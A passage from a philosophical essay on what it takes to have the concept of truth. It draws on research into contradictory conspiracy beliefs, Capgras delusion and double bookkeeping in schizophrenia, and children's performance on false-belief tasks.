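The modern dispute began with *Dead and Alive* by Wood, Douglas and Sutton (2012). They asked 137 psychology students at a British university to rate their agreement with various conspiracy theories from 1 to 7. Three of the theories were about Princess Diana, who died in a car crash in 1997. According to one, she faked her own death. According to another, a rogue group in the secret service killed her. According to the third, she was killed by business enemies of the family of Dodi Fayed, who died with her.

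Students who agreed more that Diana had faked her death also tended to agree more that business enemies had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with the theory about the secret service was only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

In a second study, 102 students rated two theories about the 2011 raid in which American forces killed Osama bin Laden. One was that he was already dead before the raid, and the other was that he was still alive. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.21, which disappeared once the researchers allowed for how strongly each student suspected a cover-up. Wood and colleagues concluded that people accept almost any theory that contradicts the official account, and that believing bin Laden is alive is "apparently no obstacle" to believing that he has been dead for years.

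The ratings don't support that conclusion. The average rating for the faked death was 1.52 out of 7, so hardly anybody in the study believed it. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems*, adds that finding a theory more plausible than other people do is not the same as believing it. In an example he borrows from Lee Basham, someone who has lost her keys may strongly suspect that they are in the front door, and also that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places.

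Suspicions like these can be consistent. Suppose one person gives the official account of Diana's death a 98 per cent chance, murder 1.5 per cent and a faked death 0.5 per cent. A more suspicious person gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The second person rates both conspiracy theories higher, but each person's figures add up to 100 per cent.

van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested a further explanation, that the correlation comes mostly from people who reject both theories. They ran four new studies with 7,641 participants, who rated 28 pairs of contradictory theories from 1 to 5 and also said whether they believed the official account. The correlation was positive for all 28 pairs among people who believed it. If people really do accept contradictory theories, it should also be positive among those who reject the official account, but it usually wasn't:

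| Participants | Pairs of theories | Positive correlation among people who rejected the official account | Negative correlation among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 796 in the United Kingdom | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 5,261 in the Netherlands | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 796 in the United States | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 788 in the United States | 8 | 0 | 6 |

The remaining nine pairs had no clear correlation either way. Across the combined studies, van Prooijen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 among people who believed the official accounts and −0.13 among those who didn't. For pairs that required somebody to be both dead and alive, the correlation was −0.25 among those who rejected the official account.

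An invented example shows how a misleading correlation can arise. Of 100 people, 80 trust the official account and answer 1 to both conspiracy theories. Of the remaining 20, ten answer 4 to the murder and 2 to the faked death, and the other ten do the reverse. The correlation between the two answers is 0.52 across all 100 people, although nobody agrees with both theories. Among the 20 who doubt the official account, it is −1.

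One exception comes from the Dutch study, where people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to agree that it isn't happening if they also agreed that it is happening but humans don't cause it (a correlation of 0.33). Perhaps some of them meant the second claim as a fallback. Some of the American groups were also very small, with only 39 people in one study rejecting the official account of bin Laden's death. A few participants did agree with both theories in a pair. Van Prooijen calls such people "the exceptions, not the rule" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Conspiracy Theorists May Not Always Think Rationally*.

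Interviews help explain why some people accept contradictions. In *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković surveyed 252 people in Serbia and interviewed some who had given contradictory answers. Some agreed with what they took to be the main point of each theory and ignored the rest. Others treated the theories as different possibilities.

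In *Consistently Inconsistent*, Petrović (2025) studies "doublethink", a tendency to hold conflicting beliefs, such as that everyone should have to vote and that some people shouldn't be allowed to. People who scored high on it were worse at spotting inconsistencies. She tried to reduce it in three experiments with 1,071 participants, including one that made people compare their own conflicting beliefs, but all three failed. She then interviewed 15 people, who knew that their beliefs conflicted and didn't think this was a bad thing, but still offered ways of reconciling them.

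### How one person can hold inconsistent beliefs

The philosopher David Lewis gave a simple example from his own life in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to believe three things about the town of Princeton:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east to west.
- The nearby railway runs roughly north to south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis said that he never believed all three at once, because his beliefs were in fragments. He used different fragments in different situations, and never all of them at once. He also didn't go on to believe everything that follows from a contradiction, because nothing absurd follows from the beliefs in any one fragment.

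Lewis had the concept of truth all along. In each situation he would have said that the belief he was using was true, and when he noticed the conflict, he saw that at least one of his three beliefs had to be false.

Evans-Pritchard described the Azande in much the same way. They used their beliefs about witchcraft when they had a particular death or illness to explain, and the contradictions became obvious only when he wrote the beliefs down side by side. The secrecy around vengeance kept the beliefs further apart. These observations are independent evidence that the beliefs were fragmented. Without such evidence, we could explain away any contradiction by inventing a fragment for each half of it.

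Fragmentation doesn't explain Prince Gangura or Petrović's interviewees, who had noticed the conflict. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak's account of rationality allows for them. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), he argued that a person with beliefs must make some of the inferences that would be useful to her and remove some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs, but needn't make every inference or remove every inconsistency.

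Part of his reason is that nobody could do more. One way to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false for its basic claims. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n claims, so ten claims have 1,024. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running for 20 billion years, it could not have finished checking 138 independent claims. Quicker methods exist for many sets of beliefs, but no person compares everything she believes, and someone who tried would have no time to do anything else.

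It can even be reasonable to keep beliefs that one knows are inconsistent. In 1965 David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. Yet if the book makes 300 independent statements, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that it contains no mistakes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. She has good reason for each of her beliefs, including the belief that at least one of the others is false. She couldn't have that last belief without the concept of truth.

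### When a contradiction would count against the concept

Knowingly accepting a contradiction therefore doesn't show that someone lacks the concept of truth. It matters more whether calling something true ever leads her to reject anything. Priest accepts that a few sentences are both true and not true, but he rejects many other claims, including most of his critics' claims about those sentences.

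Suppose a caretaker says it is true that the hall is locked and also true that it isn't. She may mean two different doors, or that the lock is broken, or she may have locked the hall this morning and forgotten that someone opened it at noon. If she means the same door at the same time, we can ask her about other things. Suppose she says it is true that it is raining, that there is milk in the fridge and that her brother is at home, and also that the opposite of each is true. Then her word "true" doesn't seem to rule anything out.

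A caretaker who says it is "true" that the hall is locked and also "true" that it isn't may still have the concept of truth, even if she doesn't use the word "true" for it. Jennings remarks that the difficulty with being told that it is raining and not raining is that "we cannot both take and not take the umbrella". If the caretaker fetches the key before she goes to the hall, is surprised to find the door open and says "Oh, it isn't locked", she has treated one of the two claims as wrong. She probably then means something else by "true", such as *worth mentioning*.

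The case against her is much stronger if she accepts a claim and its opposite together, on every subject and however we word them, and never takes anything back, corrects anyone or looks again because two reports conflict. We would then have no reason to think that she can regard anything as true and not false. It would also be hard to say what she believes about the hall, since nothing she says or does would suggest that she thinks it is locked rather than open.

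## Delusions that survive all evidence

Someone with Capgras delusion believes that a double has replaced a person close to him, usually a parent or spouse. He may say that the double looks exactly like his father, and still insist for years that the man is a double, whatever his family and doctors tell him. Yet he often reasons well about other things, and he can usually tell when he has made an ordinary mistake.

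Capgras delusion is named after the French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras, who described it with a colleague in 1923. Their patient believed that doubles had replaced her husband 80 times (Ellis and Lewis, 2001). The delusion is rare and most often accompanies paranoid schizophrenia, but it can also follow a head injury or stroke.

### A man who knew his father on the telephone

*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old man who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He recovered his speech and intelligence, but for two years he regarded his father, and to a lesser degree his mother, as an impostor. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," he said. His parents said he never doubted who they were when they spoke on the telephone.

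When the researchers asked why anyone would pretend to be his father, DS replied, "That is what is so surprising, Doctor". He suggested that his father might have employed the man to take care of him and pay his bills. So DS could see that his story was odd, and he tried to explain the oddity.

*Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023) reports an interview with a woman who had believed that parts of her brain were made of starlight. She could now see that "it makes no sense", but deep inside she still felt that it was true. The philosophers Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, whose work Ohlhorst discusses in *Rationalism*, point out that patients often admit their delusion is hard to believe, and would find a similar story about somebody else absurd.

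A patient who says that his story is true, even though nobody will believe it, distinguishes what is true from what people will believe. If by "true" he meant *what most people believe*, he would have to conclude from everyone's disbelief that his story wasn't true. He doesn't conclude this, so he probably means something else by "true". He may still be a very poor judge of whether the story is true.

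### Measuring recognition through the skin

People usually sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than a stranger's. Researchers can measure this by passing a small current between two fingers, because sweat conducts electricity. Some people with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise faces, still show the larger response to faces they used to know. In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested that the reverse happens in Capgras delusion, where the patient recognises the face but lacks the usual emotional response. They predicted that Capgras patients would sweat no more at familiar faces than at unfamiliar ones.

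Ellis, Young and colleagues later tested the prediction on five psychiatric patients with Capgras delusion, five psychiatric patients without it and five healthy people. Only the patients with the delusion failed to respond more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. They responded to a repeated loud tone much as the healthy people did, so a general lack of response doesn't seem to explain the result.

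Hirstein and Ramachandran then tested DS in three sessions, using pictures of his family, celebrities and strangers. They showed each picture for two seconds and recorded the largest response between one and five seconds after it appeared. The average responses, in microsiemens, were:

| | Familiar faces | Unfamiliar faces |
|---|---|---|
| DS, first session | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| DS, second session | 0.64 | 0.55 |
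| DS, third session | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Six students, lowest and highest averages | 0.19 to 0.76 | 0.03 to 0.27 |

Five of the six students responded significantly more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, while none of DS's differences was statistically significant. But in the first session DS's average response to familiar faces was four times his response to strangers, and he saw only seven familiar and eight unfamiliar faces, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* notes that the support for this kind of explanation comes from a handful of case studies.

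DS's eyesight doesn't explain the delusion. He recognised Bill Clinton and Albert Einstein, and he could say which emotion a face expressed. Asked whether two photographs showed the same stranger, he was right 14 times out of 16, while healthy people made no mistakes. He didn't have the delusion on the telephone, which also suggests that the fault lay in how he responded to faces. Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, report the opposite pattern in a patient whose Capgras delusion concerned voices.

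### Why a missing feeling is not enough

A man who feels nothing when he sees his father could conclude that something is wrong with himself rather than that his father is an impostor. Two-factor theories of delusion therefore propose a second fault. The first factor explains why he thinks of an impostor, and the second explains why he accepts the idea and continues to believe it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the first factor seems too weak by itself. Suppose that before a man looks at his wife, he should put the chance that a double has replaced her at one in a million, and that the missing response is 1,000 times as likely if she is a double as if she is his wife. By Bayes' theorem, he should still be about 99.9 per cent sure that she is his wife after the response fails to occur. He should be surer still if he knows that he has had a head injury, because that would explain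 the missing response just as well.

Hinzen, Rosselló and McKenna (2016), in *Can delusions be understood linguistically?*, make a similar comparison with people who have phantom limbs or ringing in the ears, whose experiences are just as compelling but who reject the obvious false explanation. *What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) identifies the second factor as impaired evaluation of hypotheses. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest damage to a mechanism in the right half of the brain that normally checks whether beliefs are consistent. DS had a fracture on the right side of his skull, but his scan showed damage on both sides, so his case doesn't settle where such a mechanism would be.

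Direct evidence for the second factor is hard to find. In one well-known experiment, people see beads drawn from one of two jars. One jar holds 85 black beads and 15 white ones, and the other holds the reverse. They say which jar the beads come from as soon as they are sure. In 1988 Huq, Garety and Hemsley found that patients with schizophrenia decided after fewer beads than healthy people did, and many later studies replicated the result. But Hinzen and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to link this haste to how severe a patient's delusions are, or even to whether the patient has any at all.

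Deciding early isn't very unreasonable in this task either. If the jars are equally likely at the start and the first two beads are black, the chance that they come from the mostly black jar is already about 97 per cent. A patient who stops there is hasty, but he has drawn the right conclusion from what he saw.

Theorists also disagree about how much of the reasoning a patient is aware of. Young (2014), in *Amending the revisionist model of the Capgras delusion*, discusses accounts on which the brain reaches the conclusion unconsciously, so the first thing the patient notices is the finished belief. Young thinks these accounts understate the role of the patient's experience. But if these accounts are right, they help explain why a patient may be unable to give reasons, because he can't go back over steps he never consciously took.

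Max Coltheart and his colleagues describe the second factor as a failure in a system that rapidly checks whether beliefs are true. A patient whose checking system fails to reject a false belief need not have lost the concept of truth, and may still be able to think of beliefs as false. Similarly, a proofreader who stops noticing spelling mistakes still knows what a spelling mistake is, and accepts that he has missed one when somebody shows him a dictionary.

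### Whether the patient's words have changed meaning

John Campbell argued in 2001 that we may have misunderstood what such patients are saying. His argument starts from Davidson's principle of charity and runs roughly as follows:

1. We can say what someone believes only if we treat him as largely rational.
2. If a patient's words have their usual meaning, we can't see him as rational, because he has no good reason for what he says and no reason against it moves him.
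3. But he does have beliefs, hopes and fears.
4. So his words don't have their usual meaning.

To explain the change, Campbell uses an idea from Wittgenstein's late notes on certainty. People take some convictions, such as "I have a body", for granted when they investigate anything else. Campbell suggests that a delusion becomes a conviction of this kind, and that the patient's words change meaning to fit it. His clearest example is Cotard delusion, in which a patient says that he is dead. For him, "I am dead" no longer implies "I have stopped breathing", so he and his doctors mean different things by "dead". In Capgras delusion, "impostor" or "my wife" would have to change meaning in a similar way.

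Bayne and Pacherie reply that it seems quite clear what the Capgras patient believes, namely that an impostor has replaced his wife. They add that a conviction on which everything else depended should change many other beliefs, but these delusions often have few effects. Many patients also find their delusions bizarre, which they shouldn't if they took them for granted.

Ohlhorst defends a more modest version, in which the change of meaning is very local. A man who says he is dead may treat himself as the only exception and expect other dead people not to move or breathe. This answers the worry about how far the change would spread, but it makes a change of meaning hard to tell from a mistake. If he uses "dead" like everyone else except when he talks about himself, it is simpler to say he has a false belief about himself.

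DS is also difficult to fit into Campbell's account. DS reasoned that his father might have hired the impostor to pay DS's bills, which makes sense if "my father", "hired" and "impostor" have their usual meanings. He also recognised his father on the phone. If Campbell were still right that the meanings of DS's words had changed, DS might be saying something true that his doctors misunderstood. His case would then no longer be an example of persistent false belief. It would also give us no reason to think that he lacked the concept of truth, because the words that had changed meaning would be his words for people and doubles.

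### Whether a delusion is a belief at all

In step 1, Campbell assumes that believers must be largely rational. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti rejects this assumption and thinks delusions are irrational beliefs. She argues that ordinary beliefs can have every feature that seems to disqualify delusions from being beliefs. People hold on to flattering opinions of themselves against the evidence, and a man who is sure his roof will leak in the next storm may do nothing about it. She claims only that treating delusions as beliefs is at least as good as the alternatives, and in some respects better.

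Some patients act as if they believe what they say. Zigic and Aljukic (2025), in *Capgras syndrome in an elderly patient with severe organic comorbidities and aggression*, describe an 84-year-old man who told his wife that she was not his wife. He demanded to see her identity card and threatened to report her to the police, and when she locked herself in the bathroom, he broke down the door. Calkam, Igoumenou and Bell (2025), in *Delusional Misidentification Syndromes and Violent Offending*, found 16 published cases of severe violence by people with delusions about the identity of a person or thing, 13 of which involved Capgras delusion. They looked only for violent cases, so we can't infer from these figures how often such patients become violent. But these cases make it hard to maintain that Capgras delusion is always just a way of talking.

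A man who asks for the woman's identity card knows that a document could help show whether she is his wife. His conviction doesn't settle that question for other people, and he is looking for evidence about it, even if he would explain away whatever he found on the card.

Gregory Currie thinks that a delusion is something the patient imagines and mistakes for a belief. People can imagine things without evidence, and what they imagine needn't fit what they believe or affect what they do. Keith Frankish suggests instead that the patient has accepted a claim, meaning that he has adopted a policy of using it in his conscious reasoning. A lawyer may do this when she argues throughout a trial from the premise that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. A patient with such a policy could say that his nurses are poisoning him and still eat the lunch they serve.

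Neither view fits the man with the identity card very well, but they may be right about other patients. Noordhof's *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism* distinguishes the strong claim that delusions essentially involve some state other than belief from the weak claim that some delusions do. The weak claim is easier to defend, since psychiatrists use the word "delusion" for very different conditions.

If Currie is right, the patient only imagines that his father is an impostor, and his lasting error is to think he believes it. He will then say it is true that his father is an impostor, because people generally call true what they think they believe. This would be another wrong use of "true" that doesn't come from lacking the concept.

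### Patients who live in two realities

The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler noticed in 1911 that patients who called themselves emperors or popes mostly did ordinary work on the ward without complaint. He called this double bookkeeping. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* gives the example of a patient who says the nurses are trying to poison him but happily eats the food they bring. Stephensen and colleagues mention another patient, who believed the CIA had surrounded the hospital to kill him, yet strolled out to buy an ice cream.

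Stephensen and colleagues interviewed 25 Danish patients, 24 of them with schizophrenia, for one to four hours each. Twenty-four described living in two realities, the one they shared with other people and a private or psychotic one. Eighteen thought the second gave them contact with a truer level of reality. When their condition was stable, they could usually keep the two apart and seldom acted on their psychotic experiences, but in acute phases the two could collide.

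Unlike David Lewis, whose beliefs about Princeton were in separate fragments, the patients know about both of their sets of beliefs. One woman said that she lived in the world where "we know that the table is a table" and also in her own, where she had visions and heard voices. She added that she knew other people couldn't see and hear what she could.

Stephensen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to these patients to call their psychotic experiences true or false by everyday standards. They compare asking whether the experiences are real to asking someone with toothache whether the pain is real. The comparison works for a feeling of dread, but less well for a belief that CIA agents are outside the hospital, which is either true or false. The patient's trip for ice cream is very odd if he was making a claim about the street outside, but makes sense if he was describing a private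 reality. In that case, he may not have had a false belief about the street.

The patients' remarks suggest that they use the word "true" in two ways. The researchers explain that patients didn't doubt the truth of their psychotic experiences "in the sense of their importance, relevance, or meaningfulness". One patient said her vivid daydreams had an emotional reality but not an objective one, and that they could "feel true". Meaningfulness is a different concept from truth, because a thing can be meaningful and false. But she could hardly have contrasted emotional with objective reality unless she also had the ordinary concept of truth.

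None of the 25 was acutely psychotic at the time, so people in the worst phases of the illness might answer differently. Double bookkeeping also doesn't apply to everyone with delusions. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, a clinical review from May 2026, reports that many patients with schizophrenia don't look for proof of their delusions and often don't act on them, unlike patients with delusional disorder, whose main symptom is the delusion itself. People who look for proof are at least treating the claim as one that facts could support.

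### Where the fault lies

A patient who insists that his father has been replaced by a double might have a damaged concept of his father, weigh evidence badly, or lack the concept of truth. Each explanation predicts something different about what else he says and does.

| Diagnosis | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A damaged concept of his father | He can't draw ordinary conclusions about his father, such as that his father is his mother's husband, even when he isn't looking at him |
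| A fault in weighing evidence | He draws those conclusions and knows what would count against his story, but gives it far too little weight |
| No concept of truth | On every subject, he can't treat any belief as mistaken, whether it is his own or somebody else's |

DS provides some support for the first diagnosis. When shown a series of photographs of one model, he decided at the eighth that she was an older woman, and by the end he had counted three different women. He said that an old photograph of himself showed "another DS", and he once claimed that there were two Panamas. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that he opened a new file in memory when he should have added to an old one. That is a fault in keeping track of people and places. DS still knew what a father was and who his own father was, but he didn't recognize the man in front of him as that person.

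DS's father once tried to cure him with a trick. He walked into the room and announced that he was the real father and had sent the impostor away to China. DS accepted this and told the researchers that the other man had gone, but a week later he said that the impostor had come back. He changed his mind about who was in the room when he heard new testimony, but he never gave up the belief that there was an impostor. This fits a fault in weighing evidence better than it fits either of the other diagnoses.

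Hinzen and colleagues come closest to the third. They argue that a sentence can be true or false only because of its grammar, and that this kind of meaning breaks down when a patient says "I am Jesus" or "The Mafia is trying to kill me". They also argue that a deluded patient doesn't say "I think I am Jesus", because that would admit he might be wrong.

The Mafia example counts against Hinzen and colleagues. They say that the patient's sentence lacks its normal meaning because it isn't connected with anything that he and his listener have established. But a frightened witness might say the same words to a policeman he has never met, and they would be true or false. Stephensen and colleagues also quote a patient who says "I think" there are supernatural beings controlling the world. Hinzen and colleagues could reply that hers was only a partial delusion, which they treat as a special case.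 But they accept that deluded patients speak normally about ordinary topics, so at most they have described a failure confined to the delusion.

Patients with schizophrenia do worse than healthy people on tests of understanding what others think, but most studies find no link between poor results and delusions in particular. This makes it less likely that delusions come from a general inability to think of beliefs as true or false, since deluded patients should then do especially badly on these tests.

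Some patients also come to describe their own delusion as a mistake. One man in the Danish study, who had long thought he was Jesus, said that now that he felt better, he knew this was a delusion. *Severe adolescent-onset schizophrenia with Capgras syndrome and remission during clozapine-centered treatment*, a case report from July 2026, describes a young patient who misidentified a father and recovered on clozapine after two other drugs had not helped enough. Treatment might restore a lost concept, so questioning such patients about something other than the delusion while they are still deluded would be more informative. A patient who says "I thought lunch was at twelve, but I was wrong" while insisting that his father is a double can already think of one of his own beliefs as false.

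## Young children who cannot yet attribute false beliefs

A patient who is sure that his father is a double can often still say that he was wrong about lunch. Children who have just turned three usually can't say that they were wrong, even about a belief they held a minute ago. Suppose a researcher shows a child a crayon box, and the child says there are crayons in it. The child then opens it and finds sweets. If the researcher asks what she thought was in the box before she opened it, she will probably answer "sweets". She will probably also say that a friend who has never looked inside thinks there are sweets in it.

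This child knows what is in the box and doesn't have unusually many false beliefs, but she seems not to understand that anyone could be wrong about what is in it. On the false-belief proposal, she won't have the concept of truth until she understands this.

### Maxi and the chocolate

The best-known false-belief task comes from a 1983 paper by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, describe it as follows:

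1. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play.
2. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer.
3. Maxi comes back.
4. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

Maxi didn't see the move, so the right answer is the cupboard. Researchers usually also ask where the chocolate really is and where Maxi put it, to check that the child has followed the story. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that none of the three-year-olds in the original experiment passed.

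Wellman and colleagues combined results from 77 reports on tasks of this kind. At 30 months, children gave the wrong answer more than 80 per cent of the time. At 44 months they were right half the time, and a year later about 75 per cent of the time. Nearly all the tasks had two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. Children of 41 months and younger did significantly worse than that, which means they weren't guessing. They expected Maxi to look where the chocolate really was. They did just as badly when asked about their own earlier belief, as with the crayon box.

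A child could fail the false-belief task for reasons unrelated to her concepts. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task is hard even for someone who understands that beliefs can be false. She has to follow two characters, work out what one of them couldn't have seen, and remember where the chocolate was and where it is now.

Wellman and colleagues found that some changes made the task easier. For example, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times higher if the chocolate was gone when children heard the question. But this would raise a success rate of 20 per cent only to about 35 per cent, which is still worse than guessing. This change also helped older children as much as younger ones. So the difficulty of the task doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement between ages three and five, and Wellman and colleagues conclude that children come to understand belief in a new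 way.

### What infants expect

In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-old infants seemed to understand false belief. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without her seeing it. She then reached into one of the boxes and paused. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. When she hadn't seen the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the box where the toy was, as if they expected her to act on her false belief.

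If Onishi and Baillargeon were right, children understand false belief more than two years before they can answer the question about Maxi. But Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested a simpler explanation, that infants may just have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant could use this rule without thinking of anybody's belief as false.

Other researchers have also struggled to repeat the infant results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) found that 18-month-olds' looking times showed no clear expectation about what someone with a false belief would do. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four measures. They could not reproduce earlier results from tasks that recorded where children looked before an action, or from tasks in which children interacted with an adult. Zimmer cites a survey, which included unpublished studies, in which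 failed or partial replications outnumbered successful ones.

Some newer evidence favours early understanding. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched characters open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If the characters hadn't seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be, although that box was now empty. The toddlers seemed to judge the characters by what they were trying to do. They may have been using Perner and Ruffman's rule here too, but they would have had to combine it with an idea of who meant to help.

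The largest study so far comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between dozens of laboratories. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. Participants watched an animated chase in which one character runs into a tunnel with two exits, hides in a box by one exit, and then moves to a box by the other. The chaser either sees these moves or is away for all of them. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds while the researchers record which exit the participant looks at.

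Someone who keeps track of what the chaser knows should look more at the exit near the hidden character when the chaser saw it hide there. The estimates in the full manuscript, which Zimmer reprints, imply roughly these shares of the time spent looking at either exit:

| | Looking at the exit near the hidden character, when the chaser knew | When the chaser didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |
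| Adults | 58% | 38% |

Adults did what the researchers predicted, and toddlers did the opposite. The toddlers had looked towards the correct exit in simpler practice scenes, so they could follow a chase. But Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers can't tell a knowing chaser from an ignorant one, or can but didn't show it here. Powell and colleagues replicated an earlier finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance, which suggests that the chase may have been a poor test for toddlers.

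ManyBabies 2 compared knowledge with ignorance and left false belief for later studies, so its results don't settle whether Onishi and Baillargeon were right. *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, a reply to three defenders of the infant findings, calls it an open question whether infants have a rich understanding of other minds. The results with older children are much more reliable, so an argument about when children acquire the concept of truth has to rely mainly on them.

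### The argument from passing the task

The argument that children acquire the concept of truth at about four can be put like this:

1. A child who passes the task thinks of Maxi's belief as false.
2. Nobody can think of a belief as false without the concept of truth.
3. A child who can't yet think of anyone's belief as false can't tell truth from falsity, so she lacks the concept of truth.
4. Children begin to pass the task at about four.
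5. So they acquire the concept of truth at about four.

The first premise could be wrong if children pass by following a rule such as "people who didn't see what happened get it wrong". There are only two places to look, so this rule gives the right answer about Maxi. One reason to suspect that children use such a rule was that older children had trouble with tasks in which the character's belief is true. But Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) found that this trouble disappeared after some changes to the tasks, and take this to support the usual view that children who pass understand false belief.

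Hannes Rakoczy describes the change at about four as a "crucial conceptual transition". On this view, younger children understand that people see and want different things, but not that someone can represent the world inaccurately. This doesn't show that children acquire the concept of truth at four, because younger children may already understand that a statement is false without understanding how someone could believe it.

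Asay rejects the third premise for roughly this reason, noting that children under four already disbelieve some of what they hear. He adds that they can attribute beliefs that match their own, and he thinks nobody can understand what it is to believe something without understanding what it is for something to be true.

The age at which children pass other tasks supports his view that the improvement at four is in their skill with other points of view. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) note that children begin to pass many perspective-taking tasks at around four. Older children still struggle to understand that someone's beliefs about an object depend on how he has come across it. For example, a man may see that something is a die without realising that it is also an eraser. It would be harder to explain why so many perspective-taking tasks become easier together if children simply acquired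 the concept of truth at four.

Asay's point about matching beliefs is weaker. Suppose a child ignores what Maxi believes and always says he will look where the chocolate is. She will be right whenever his belief about its location is true. Her correct answers about people with true beliefs are therefore poor evidence that she attributes beliefs to them. Asay's reply depends mostly on how young children deal with false statements.

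### Rejecting a false statement

Infants notice when someone uses the wrong word. Melissa Koenig and Catharine Echols reported in 2003 that 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who gave familiar objects the wrong names than at one who named them correctly. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, review later work in which children in their second year, often using a negative word, contradicted adults who mislabelled things. They also quote an observation of a 21-month-old who pointed to a cup of milk, said "Beer!", laughed, and then said "Beer no!"

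These children may not know that what they heard, or said, was false. A child who hears "shoe" while looking at a cup may notice only that the word doesn't go with the thing, and her "no" might mean that people don't call it a shoe. She could react in the same way to a hat on someone's foot, which is odd but not false.

Refusing to rely on a bad source doesn't require the concept of falsity either. Mascaro and Morin give the example of vervet monkeys, which respond less to the calls of another monkey that has repeatedly misled them. The monkeys may simply have learned not to use that source. If young children treat false statements in the same way, as things to ignore, they needn't think of them as false.

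Mascaro and Morin found a way to separate these possibilities. Someone who merely ignores a statement learns nothing from it, but someone who knows it is false can conclude that things are otherwise. They told French children that they had hidden a coin in one of two closed boxes. In most of the games, a puppet then chose a box, and the experimenter said whether the puppet was right. The table shows how often children drew the correct conclusion about the coin:

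| Children | What the experimenter said | Correct choices | Correct on standard false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 two-year-olds | The coin is not in this box | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| The same 13 | The puppet says it is in this box, but "it's not true" | 3 of 13 | Not tested |
| 32 three-year-olds | The puppet says it is in this box, but "it's not true" | 23 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| 18 other three-year-olds | The puppet says it is in this box, but is mistaken | 86% | 22% |
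| The same 18 | The puppet believes it is in this box, but is mistaken | 75% | 22% |

If the three-year-olds had taken "it's not true" to mean only that they should ignore the puppet, they would have guessed, and about 16 of the 32 would have chosen the other box. Instead 23 did, and guessing would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time. The children also couldn't see into either box, so they had no visible mismatch to react to. They used the falsity of what the puppet said to work out where the coin was.

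A sceptic might reply that these children heard "it's not true that the coin is in the white box" simply as "the coin is not in the white box". The two-year-olds understood a sentence like that, which requires only an understanding of "not". This explanation works less well when the experimenter says that the frog is mistaken, because the child then has to combine what the frog said or believed with the information that it was wrong.

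Even so, the three-year-olds may not have kept the frog's mistaken belief clearly in mind. They remembered correctly 92 per cent of the time when asked which box it had touched, but only 67 per cent of the time when asked where it had said or believed the coin was. Mascaro and Morin suggest that working out the coin's location interfered with the children's memory of the false claim. If so, these children have some of the same trouble with false beliefs here as in the story about Maxi.

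The results are still strong evidence against the third premise of the argument. Among the 32 three-year-olds, 19 used "it's not true" correctly but failed the standard false-belief task, and only one did the reverse. The evidence about two-year-olds is less clear. Ten of the 13 followed the puppet after the experimenter had told them that what it said wasn't true. They may just not have known the word "true". In that case, the main evidence that they have the concept is that they use "not" and correct wrong labels, which they could do without having the concept. Asay's reply therefore seems right about three-year-olds but unproven for two-year-olds.

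### Which ability matters

An account of the concept of truth could require a child to reject a falsehood, revise her own belief, or think of a belief as false. The child with the crayon box revised her belief without thinking of it as false. She stopped believing there were crayons in the box when she saw the sweets, but she doesn't seem to realise that she ever believed it.

Revising a belief is the least demanding of the three. Asay quotes the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who holds that infants constantly compare what they expect with what happens, and that this gives them an implicit understanding of truth and falsity long before they can talk. Asay thinks this may fit his view that anyone who can think true or false thoughts has the concept of truth. But an infant could replace a failed expectation with a better one without thinking about the failure, much as the robot vacuum cleaner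 updates its map.

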